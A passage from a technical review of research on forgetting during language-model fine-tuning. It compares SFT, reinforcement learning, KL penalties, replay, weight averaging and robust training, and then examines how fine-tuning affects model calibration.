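Even if forgetting increases with KL, a KL penalty may not reduce it. The language models that forgot little were trained without a penalty (β = 0), and stayed close to the original model because they learned from their own samples. One group of runs in the image task did use a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, but Shenfeld and colleagues drew no separate conclusion from it. When Chen and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty, it usually made little difference to forgetting.

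The oracle experiment doesn't settle the question either. Oracle labels lead the network to a perfect solution closer to the original model, so the network loses no accuracy, but a penalty could lower KL just by making the model learn less.

The direction of the KL also differs, since the law uses forward KL while the usual penalty and the theorem use reverse KL. This made little difference in the image task, where the R² values were 0.96 and 0.93. It could matter more for language models, which have far more possible responses, because reverse KL barely increases when a model loses rare ones. Some papers on the law swap the names of the two directions.

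A deeper difficulty is that the law measures KL on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. Theory connects forgetting more directly to KL on the old task. A proof in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard inequality which implies that, for rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{loss of average reward on the old task}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{before}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{after}})}$$

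with the KL averaged over the old task's prompts. If that KL is 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives an exact version for supervised training. If the model had fully learned the old task, the increase in its loss there equals the KL between its old and new predictions on that task.

Neither result guarantees anything about KL on the new task, which is only a proxy. Shenfeld and colleagues chose it because nobody can list everything a language model could do before fine-tuning. They also say they cannot explain why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge. In the image task, training steps that produced a larger KL change on digits tended to align more closely with the direction that worsened clothing recognition. This suggests that shared weights link the KL change to forgetting, but the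 strength of that link could differ between tasks.

### Reward variance as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but explained it differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. After the last task, accuracy was on average 10.4 percentage points below its best on each task with SFT, and 2.3 points below with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test outside the training tasks, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO.

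The SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher than the GRPO runs, and GRPO learned less on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, SFT raised accuracy from 22% to 62%, while GRPO raised it to 41%. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore come from GRPO changing the model less and learning less.

Lai and colleagues used a KL penalty in their GRPO runs, with β = 0.01, so they repeated the sequence without it. Average final accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable on the later tasks and had to be restarted several times. On a test of whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture, accuracy with written reasoning fell from 88.5% to 74.2% when the penalty was removed. They concluded that the penalty was not the main protection against forgetting, though it helped to stabilise training.

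Their theoretical explanation concerns the size of each update in the directions that matter to old tasks. They define a "forgetting risk" that grows with this size, and argue that

$$\text{average risk of an RL update}\approx\mathrm{Var}[r]\times\text{risk of an SFT update}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ is the variance of the reward over the model's own responses. With rewards of 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 if the model is right half the time, 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, and zero if it is always right or always wrong. Reinforcement learning would then leave old knowledge alone whenever it has little to learn from a prompt, whereas SFT continues to push towards its example.

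This is a poor fit for GRPO, the main algorithm in the experiments. GRPO divides each response's deviation from the average reward by the standard deviation, which cancels the variance factor unless all the rewards are equal. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, should therefore have forgotten clearly less, but its gap was 2.1 points, almost the same as GRPO's 2.3.

Chen and colleagues argued against the variance explanation using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that does not adjust rewards relative to an average. REINFORCE also forgot much less than SFT, but it sometimes learned very little. On arithmetic puzzles it improved Llama 3.1 8B by 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so its low forgetting there is weak evidence. The chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor* is more convincing because it compared the algorithms at similar levels of new-task performance.

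### When on-policy training is not enough

Learning from one's own samples doesn't always prevent forgetting. In Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, the subject is robot models that learn a series of manipulation tasks one after another. The standard setup combined a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The researchers then changed one of these at a time:

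| Setup | Loss on earlier tasks (points) | Final average success |
|---|---|---|
| All three components | 0.3 | 81% |
| SFT instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 30% |
| Small network instead of a large pretrained model | 11.4 | 13% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.9 | 7% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that on-policy reinforcement learning alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. But the run without LoRA involved more than forgetting, since the model also ended up far worse at the tasks it was being trained on. Its average success had been about 57% before any training. Lai and colleagues trained all the weights of their model by reinforcement learning and saw little forgetting, which suggests that LoRA isn't always necessary.

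This result challenges the claim that on-policy training keeps a model close to the original. It may still be consistent with the forgetting law, since the run that collapsed may also have moved far in KL. Hu and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights instead. Even with a much larger trainable addition, LoRA lost only 0.6 points, although its changes were about as complex on average as those of full training. Full training spread its changes much less evenly across layers, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this overwrote old knowledge in a few of them.

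A simulation by Chen and colleagues shows another limit. They represented a model's behaviour as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and trained it to move the second curve to a target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that SFT on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, because keeping that curve does not improve the fit to the new data. In the simulation, reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact when the target was fairly near, but began to cause forgetting as the target moved further away. When the model had only one curve, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model already having behaviour near the new task that it can adjust.

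### Later tests of the law

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the law only for policies that are equally successful on the new task, and uses it to derive how a poorly matched teacher causes forgetting. That restriction is sensible because direct tests of the law have given mixed results.

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL on the new task for their own models. The table lists the KL for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points. SFT used responses from a larger Llama model, while Self-SFT used correct responses sampled from the original model.

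| New task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| General knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting on every task, as the law predicts. The law was less accurate at ranking the two kinds of SFT. Across this model and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six comparisons. The overall correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

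That figure combines tasks whose KL values are hardly comparable. GRPO on arithmetic had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points, while Self-SFT on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. KL adds up over tokens, so tasks with longer responses can produce larger values for the same change per token. No single KL limit would therefore be safe for every task.

The Self-SFT results also complicate the oracle experiment. The oracle is the original model filtered to correct responses, so correct responses sampled from the original model are samples from the oracle. Such labels caused the least forgetting in the image task but severe forgetting here. A likely reason is that the team sampled only five responses per prompt and trained on them twice, so the model could learn those particular responses instead of the whole distribution. When the team sampled new responses from the current model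 at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent. Evidently, a target distribution close to the original model doesn't prevent forgetting if training doesn't reproduce that distribution.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, 2026) applied the broader idea to teaching models new facts from documents. Their method trains the model to match the predictions its original version makes after reading the preceding text. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's instruction-following score by nearly 15 points, while their method lowered it by less than 5. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning left the drop roughly as large.

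Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report the most direct apparent contradiction in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, using the same language model and science dataset as *RL's Razor*. Their reinforcement learning model forgot less than their SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence from the original. They suggest that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the internal circuits that perform the task. The reinforcement learning model kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original circuit, compared with 52% for SFT.

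This isn't a clean test of the law, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues defined KL on the old tasks, not the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so it may have reversed some of the forgetting caused by SFT. And they identified the circuits using chemistry questions, the new task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the circuits behind the older abilities. Their result shows that a larger KL can accompany less forgetting even when KL is defined on the old tasks, where the theoretical connection is closest. The inequality allows this because it sets only an upper limit on how much a model can lose at a given KL.

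## Does adding a KL penalty reduce forgetting?

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without a KL penalty, then compare how much each version forgets when both do similarly well on the new task. In a partial version of this test, InstructGPT's developers raised the penalty's weight, β, a hundredfold and still couldn't restore the reading-comprehension scores. Later experiments suggest that a penalty computed on the new task's prompts adds little when the model learns from its own samples. The penalty has helped more when training would otherwise have changed the model a lot, or when researchers computed it on prompts for the abilities they wanted to keep.

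### A stronger penalty or averaged weights?

Lin, Lin and colleagues (*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, 2023) applied the InstructGPT recipe to OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on a public set of chatbot conversations, then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. To measure forgetting, they tested the model before and after the preference training on reading comprehension, French–English translation and multiple-choice questions about common sense. Reading and translation scores fell steadily as the reward rose, while common-sense scores rose, then fell.

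For the KL penalty, they trained the model by PPO with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty partly reduced the forgetting, but the model also earned less reward. They compared this with model averaging, which mixes the weights from before preference training ($\theta_0$) with those from after it ($\theta$):

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a much better trade-off between reward and old-task scores than the KL penalty did. For example, if a weight was 0.30 before training and 0.50 after, an equal mixture sets it to 0.40. Averaging is also easier to tune, because many mixtures can be made from one trained model, whereas each value of β needs its own training run.

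The experiment has no run with β = 0, so it can't show how much forgetting the penalty prevented in total. With β below 0.05, PPO training broke down before reaching its highest reward, across more than 20 runs. Typically, the model suddenly refused to answer or wrote incomplete sentences. The penalty was therefore necessary for a usable policy in this setup, which is a separate benefit from preserving translation.

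Averaging may do better because it affects the model's behaviour on every prompt, including French sentences, while the penalty compares the two models only on preference-training prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the new and old weights, which doesn't depend on prompts, and averaging still did better.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different internal features, and the averaged model can use both. They expected the largest benefit in the lowest layers, where different tasks have most in common. To check this, they divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the lowest block improved both the reward and the old-task scores.

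They then gave each block its own mixing ratio and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an existing model trained with Direct Preference Optimization. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, but a higher win rate usually comes with lower reading and translation scores, and here all three improved.

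### Why did replay do worse than in InstructGPT?

Lin and colleagues also tested replay, adding up to four times as much pretraining text as preference-training data. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, where replay was clearly the better remedy.

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams compared different methods. OpenAI compared replay against a stronger KL penalty and didn't report a test of averaging. Lin and colleagues compared replay against averaging using rejection sampling, in which the model generates 32 responses per prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. They tested the KL penalty with PPO instead, so their results don't rank replay against the penalty.

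The choice of benchmarks also matters. OpenAI tuned its pretraining mix on SQuADv2 and DROP. Both test reading comprehension, the only area where replay also performed best in the later experiment. On translation, the mix recovered only about 10 of the 15 points that the largest InstructGPT model had lost.

Lin and colleagues suggest that replay fell short because it covered so little of the pretraining data, at most 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens. They put this at about 0.03%, although their token counts give 0.13%. Their explanation is only partly convincing, because a random sample keeps the proportions of the full dataset. If 1% of the pretraining text exercises some ability, so does about 1% of the replayed text, or 16 million tokens. Low coverage should mainly hurt abilities that depend on rare kinds of text.

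Replay may also have trained the model towards the wrong target. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting relative to a model that already followed instructions, whereas raw pretraining text trains a model to continue documents. OpenAI had mixed 10% pretraining text into the supervised stage as well, so its starting model had already been trained to do both. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

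### Removing the penalty from reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues found that GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT. Their GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so the penalty was an obvious possible explanation. The difference was large even in ordinary conversation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark before training, 0.0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

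The team then repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty (β = 0), using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same on all three training tasks, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions, where GRPO without the penalty did not match the penalised version.

The penalty made a difference in the one case where the 8B Llama model noticeably forgot. With the penalty, the model lost 3.4 percentage points on other tasks after instruction-following training, but its scores rose slightly after training on general knowledge or arithmetic.

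The penalty was also weak. With rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The experiment is good evidence that GRPO's low forgetting doesn't come from a penalty of this size, but it doesn't show what a much stronger one would do. Lai and colleagues found that removing a penalty with an even smaller β of 0.01 barely changed final accuracy, although it made training unstable.

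### Why the model's own samples can be enough

Chen and colleagues explain their result with the two-curve simulation described earlier, in which each response is a single number. The model starts with a large curve for old knowledge, centred at −3.5 with 75% of the probability, and a small curve centred at 0.5. In the target distribution, the large curve is at −3.0 and the small one at 3.5, so the model should move its small curve three units to the right and leave the large one nearly where it is.

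The simulated SFT trains on samples from the new part of the target, around 3.5, where the model assigns almost no probability. The model first stretches its small curve towards these samples, then takes probability from the large one. When its overlap with the new part had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old part had fallen by 0.12. A lower learning rate did not help, because the model then failed to reach the new target.

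In the simulated reinforcement learning, the samples came from the model's own two curves, so training could shift the small curve and leave the large one mostly intact. When the model had only one curve, reaching the same overlap with the new target reduced its overlap with the old target by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT.

The simulation compares two ways of learning and does not vary β, so it suggests why a penalty may be unnecessary but doesn't measure the effect of adding one.

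If forgetting depends on the source of the samples, SFT should also forget less when its examples come from the current model. It did when the team generated new examples from it at the start of each pass through the data. Two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on a stronger model's responses, and forgot about as much as with GRPO. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run learned slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more.

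Lowering the learning rate was a poor substitute for refreshing the data. When the examples all came from the original model, cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy even after ten passes. Refreshing the data takes less compute than full reinforcement learning, which needs new samples at every step, and it uses no KL penalty.

### When training continues past its peak

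In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of penalties. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition peaked and then fell. They then resumed training from the best version of the model, which also served as the reference, with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.

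KL penalties with a coefficient β of up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, while β = 1 stopped both the decline and the improvement. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate rapidly, presumably because the penalty then pulled the policy back towards a weaker model.

Measurements of KL in both directions suggest why moderate penalties failed. After 100 further steps, a larger β had greatly reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty targets, but the forward KL had fallen much more slowly. We would expect this pattern if the policy kept to answers that were likely under the reference model but stopped producing many of the other answers the reference model gives.

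The earlier example of a model with two correct methods shows how small the KL penalty for such a loss can be. The reference uses one method 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If the policy always uses the more common method, its reverse KL is only 0.06 nats higher than if it keeps both in proportion. With β = 0.1, this subtracts about 0.006 from the objective, so any larger gain in reward on the training problems would outweigh it.

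Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with anchors, which are correct responses from the reference model. For every problem, they added one anchor to the group of responses from the current policy. In the example above, about one anchor in 16 would use the rarer method, even after the policy had stopped using it. Anchors alone stopped the decline. A second change, training a mixture of the policy and the reference model, raised accuracy but did not prevent a later collapse when used without the anchors.

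With both changes and 200 more training steps, average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. Scores on two broader tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, rose by 4.2 and 2.1 points. With another training algorithm, QAE, mathematics improved by 1.7 points, but the broader tests fell by 1.8 and 1.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the longer training caused some forgetting and that QAE left many of the anchors unused.

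The aim was to prevent a decline in solving new problems of the kind the model was trained on, which is closer to over-optimisation than to forgetting an unrelated skill. A high forward KL also doesn't prove that the lost responses were useful, but the success of the anchors makes this more likely, since they directly restore correct responses from the reference model.

### Penalties on prompts for the old task

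The experiments so far computed the penalty on the prompts used for the new training. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed it on prompts for skills that the model needed but wasn't being trained on.

The method trains a language model to act as an agent, for example in customer service, where it talks to customers and changes records in a database. The same model, acting as its own critic, predicts what will follow from an action, comments on the action and writes a better one. The agent then learns to produce the better action directly. The team trained the agent and the predictions, but relied on prompting alone to rewrite actions and to combine an observed result with a forecast of later events.

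As training went on, the model became worse at following the instructions for these two skills. Since its own training depended on them, the damage spread, and the score eventually collapsed to zero in every run. Hong and colleagues then added a KL loss for each skill, citing Li and Hoiem's work on image classifiers. For rewriting, the loss was

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\mathrm{rewrite}}(\cdot\mid s,a,c)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{rewrite}}_{\mathrm{init}}(\cdot\mid s,a,c)\big)$$

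where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the original action, $c$ the critic's comment, and $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ the model before training.

These losses prevented the collapse. They used reverse KL, the same direction as the usual penalty, so forward KL isn't always necessary to protect an ability. The lack of a reward on the rewriting prompts probably mattered more. Where no reward applies, the best policy under the penalty is the original model, and the developer doesn't have to choose between old behaviour and new reward.

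The added losses allowed longer training, but this did little for final performance, so the team left the losses out of the default method and stopped each run before forgetting became noticeable. They gave no scores for the runs with the added losses, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect.

### Distillation from an earlier copy

Hong's losses closely resemble on-policy distillation. In distillation, one model learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the learner writes the responses and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. When the teacher is an earlier copy of the learner and the prompts come from an old task, training minimises

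$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{earlier}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is the ordinary KL penalty with the reward removed and the prompts changed. A developer can use it during new training to limit forgetting, or afterwards to reverse it. It needs prompts for the old task and a saved copy of the model to act as the teacher, but no reference answers. On a 200-token response, the teacher provides a comparison at every token, whereas a check of the final answer provides one number for the whole response.

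The method can restore only what the teacher could do, and only on the kinds of prompt that the developer included. Because the learner generates the responses, it may also be slow to recover a way of answering that it has almost stopped using.

Huang and colleagues report that their anchors worked better than two forms of on-policy distillation that started from the same model. But they compared further progress in mathematics, which provides little evidence about repairing forgotten abilities. The method that Padmanabhan's team used to teach new facts is more relevant, since it preserved instruction following much better than a KL penalty did. However, its teacher also supplied the new facts, so the experiment did not test the preservation of old behaviour alone.

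### Forward KL as rehearsal

The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the example responses to the policy, plus a constant. Minimising forward KL from the reference model is therefore the same as doing SFT on responses sampled from it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) therefore interprets a forward KL penalty as a form of experience replay. Its method stores correct responses from the reference and trains the policy to keep them probable, while using a separate set of problems for rewards.

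Forward KL restores an answer that has become rare much more strongly than reverse KL does. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 50% each, the policy gives B only 1%, and the policy computes these probabilities from one adjustable score per answer. The gradient of forward KL then raises B's score about 11 times as strongly as the gradient of reverse KL. If B has fallen to 0.01%, the ratio is about 540. Reverse KL weights each answer by the policy's own probability, so its gradient on B's score shrinks toward zero as B becomes rarer.

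Rehearsal doesn't guarantee low forgetting, though. Chen's team used the same loss in their Self-SFT runs, and the models still forgot a good deal. The runs rehearsed responses only to the new task's prompts, which didn't represent the other abilities the team tested.

*DyJR* (2026) directly compares divergences. Its method penalises the policy for moving away from its recent versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the KL from each of two distributions to their midpoint, so it stays finite even if the policy drops an answer completely. In the 50/50 example, a policy that always gives A has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.22 from the reference, while the forward KL is infinite. The table gives average scores on six tests.

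| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8 |
| With an entropy bonus | 29.7 |
| With reverse KL to recent versions | 29.4 |
| With forward KL to recent versions | 32.5 |
| With Jensen–Shannon divergence to a fixed reference | 31.7 |
| With Jensen–Shannon divergence to recent versions | 34.1 |

Reverse KL did slightly worse than plain GRPO, while forward KL did nearly 3 points better. The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of divergence. Performance was best with a reference from the very recent past, and extending that window eightfold lowered the average from 34.1 to 30.9.

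This result is a problem for using such a penalty against forgetting, because a recent copy of the policy is a good source of varied solutions to the current problems but may already have lost abilities that the original model had. Huang's team also got higher accuracy by periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. Updating the reference in this way can support learning, but the penalty then no longer ties the policy to the original model.

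### Making the earlier model harder to damage

These remedies work only if the person who does the later training applies them, and someone who downloads an open model may use ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore changed the earlier stage of training so that later training would do less harm.

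A baseline experiment measured how much harm fine-tuning does without a KL penalty. Several models were trained for safety, then fine-tuned on school mathematics problems with a wide range of settings. Both safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models moved away from their starting points. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a KL of around 0.3 nats per token, though larger models lost less.

Sabbaghi and colleagues then trained a policy $\pi$ to earn a high reward even after the worst possible change within a KL limit $\rho$:

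$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(y)\big]$$

The method keeps the usual KL penalty towards an earlier reference model. It also uses KL to measure how far a later developer might move the model. For a fixed $\lambda$, the problem reduces to maximising $-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}]$, which gives extra weight to responses with low reward $r(y)$.

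Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 on 92% of its responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average reward, 0.92. With λ = 0.2, however, the first scores 0.90 and the second only 0.49, because later training could easily shift probability onto the second policy's zero-reward responses.

The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with GRPO and another with their robust method, and both scored 73.0% on a standard mathematics test. After fine-tuning on 25,000 programming examples, the GRPO version scored 42.3% on the same test and the robust version scored 64.5%. Both scored about 62% on a programming test, so the robust version did not retain more mathematics merely because it learned less programming. The best λ was ten times larger than in the safety experiments, in line with the larger spread of rewards.

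### Where the penalty did help

The clearest success for a KL penalty on the new task's own data comes from supervised training. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to teach Qwen models tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. LoRA added trainable parameters equal to less than 0.5% of the model's size, yet ordinary fine-tuning could still severely damage the model's general abilities, even with small datasets and few training steps.

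The team added a reverse KL penalty, weighted by β, to the SFT loss. The penalty compared the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned and reference models on the fine-tuning examples. With a suitable β, the models forgot much less general knowledge than without the penalty and learned the new task just as well. When β was too large, the models avoided forgetting only because they didn't learn the new task. The penalty added little overhead because the frozen weights already contain the reference model, so no second copy is needed in memory.

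Combining the KL penalty with replay of ordinary web text nearly eliminated the forgetting and required a modest amount of extra computation. The web text replaced the original pretraining data, which developers of open models rarely publish. The two methods complement each other because the penalty limits changes in the model's outputs on the new task's examples, while the web text covers material that those examples leave out.

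A KL penalty should help in SFT because the examples come from outside the model and can pull it far from its starting point, which leaves more drift for the penalty to prevent. The low forgetting of reinforcement learning is a weaker reason to expect a benefit. It partly inspired Riemer and colleagues, who attributed it to on-policy data and KL penalties together, but the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had no explicit penalty.

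The same reasoning applies to the reinforcement learning cases where the penalty was useful. Lin's PPO runs collapsed when the penalty was too weak, and Lai's training became unstable without it. Chen's Llama models benefited from it on only one task, the one where they forgot the most without it.

However, a KL penalty may not work even when the drift is large. It failed to restore InstructGPT's reading-comprehension scores, probably because customers' prompts rarely required reading comprehension. Hong's losses and the replay experiments by Marek's team avoided this problem by comparing the new and old models on inputs that required the ability at risk.

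## Does fine-tuning make language models overconfident?

Developers also hope that the KL penalty will keep a model from becoming overconfident. Fine-tuned models tend to give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies. But reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. In some experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the overconfidence before any KL penalty applied. The confidence models state in words follows a somewhat different pattern.

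### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and post-training made its calibration worse. The plots cover only the start and end of post-training, so they don't show which step was responsible.

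Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar decline at Anthropic in 2022. Their pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, so even a pretrained model's calibration depends on the form of the question. They then ran what they called a "quick experiment" on a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its calibration appeared to be very poor.

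A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, it lowers a probability of 99% to 86%, and one of 95% to 76%. It doesn't change the ranking of the options, so the model gives the same top answer with less confidence. Since one temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF had apparently sharpened the model's probabilities fairly evenly, and they could still be used to tell which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

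### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

The InstructGPT experiments provide indirect evidence on which training stage makes a model more certain. OpenAI's team tested for social bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, an especially hard worker is named Carl in one sentence and Jerome in the other. For each model, the team calculated the entropy of the probability split between the two sentences, which is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.4 bits for a 92/8 split. They did the same with Winogender, whose paired sentences differ in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic.

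The table gives the average entropy, in bits, for the models with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, no instruction | CrowS-Pairs, told to be respectful | Winogender, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.410 | 0.362 | 0.735 |
| SFT | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.503 |
| PPO | 0.326 | 0.270 | 0.618 |
| PPO with pretraining mix | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.737 |

The SFT model, trained without a KL penalty, was the most certain in every column. The PPO model was trained with one and was less certain, but the penalty may not be the reason. PPO started from a different supervised model, which had much less training and may have been less certain to begin with. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT and PPO models had almost the same entropy on CrowS-Pairs without an instruction.

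The pretraining mix brought entropy back to GPT-3's level only when the prompt had no instruction, probably because a bare sentence looks like pretraining text. With an instruction to be respectful, entropy was still a third lower than GPT-3's.

These tests don't measure calibration, because neither Carl nor Jerome is the right answer. A strong preference for one name may show bias, but it doesn't show miscalibration.

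Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training. They started with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and tested it on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. In almost every run, calibration worsened further with each pass over the data.

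Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on an equally large sample of conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca's examples are too alike, having been generated from only 175 original tasks. Training with LoRA instead of changing all the weights prevented most of the damage. On MMLU, one pass over the volunteers' conversations improved calibration, but further passes reversed the gain.

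They then trained the Alpaca model further by RLHF, using PPO. Calibration did not get significantly worse, even after three passes. This is the main evidence against blaming RLHF for overconfidence. However, the RLHF runs used LoRA, which had also limited the damage during supervised fine-tuning, so they may have changed the model too little to harm its calibration. The published training settings don't include a KL coefficient, so the result can't show whether a KL penalty helped.

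Two later comparisons point to preference training instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 released after successive stages of training. On multiple-choice medical questions, ECE was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give no figure for the pretrained version of this model, but its predecessor, pretrained Llama-3-8B, had an ECE of 9.5% on the same test. If the two models had similar ECE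 before fine-tuning, SFT added about 5 points and DPO about 10.

Both DPO models became miscalibrated even though DPO's objective implicitly includes a KL penalty for moving away from the better-calibrated SFT model.

These results suggest that both supervised training and preference training can cause overconfidence. Zhu's supervised training used a small, repetitive dataset, which may explain why it did so much harm. Preference training probably contributes more when it changes the model a lot.

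### Why rewards and examples affect confidence differently

Rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence even if the reward is perfect, because always giving the most likely answer maximises expected reward. A KL penalty counteracts this directly, but gives little protection if its coefficient β is small.

However, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards barely changed the Ai2 model's ECE, possibly because this stage trained the model on other kinds of question. The stage also started from a model that was already very overconfident.

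In theory, the SFT loss should be less likely than the DPO loss to make a model overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes the difference between SFT and DPO to SFT's use of a proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. For example, if A is the right answer to 60% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, the model minimises its average loss on them by giving A a probability of 60%.

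This guarantee depends on having enough varied examples. When training repeats a small set many times, the model can memorise the response to each prompt, and the loss keeps falling as the probability of that response approaches 100%. Suppose the memorised answer is A, and the model also gives A a probability of 99% on new questions where A is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on those questions is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives A 60%. Both models choose A every time, so their accuracy is the same.

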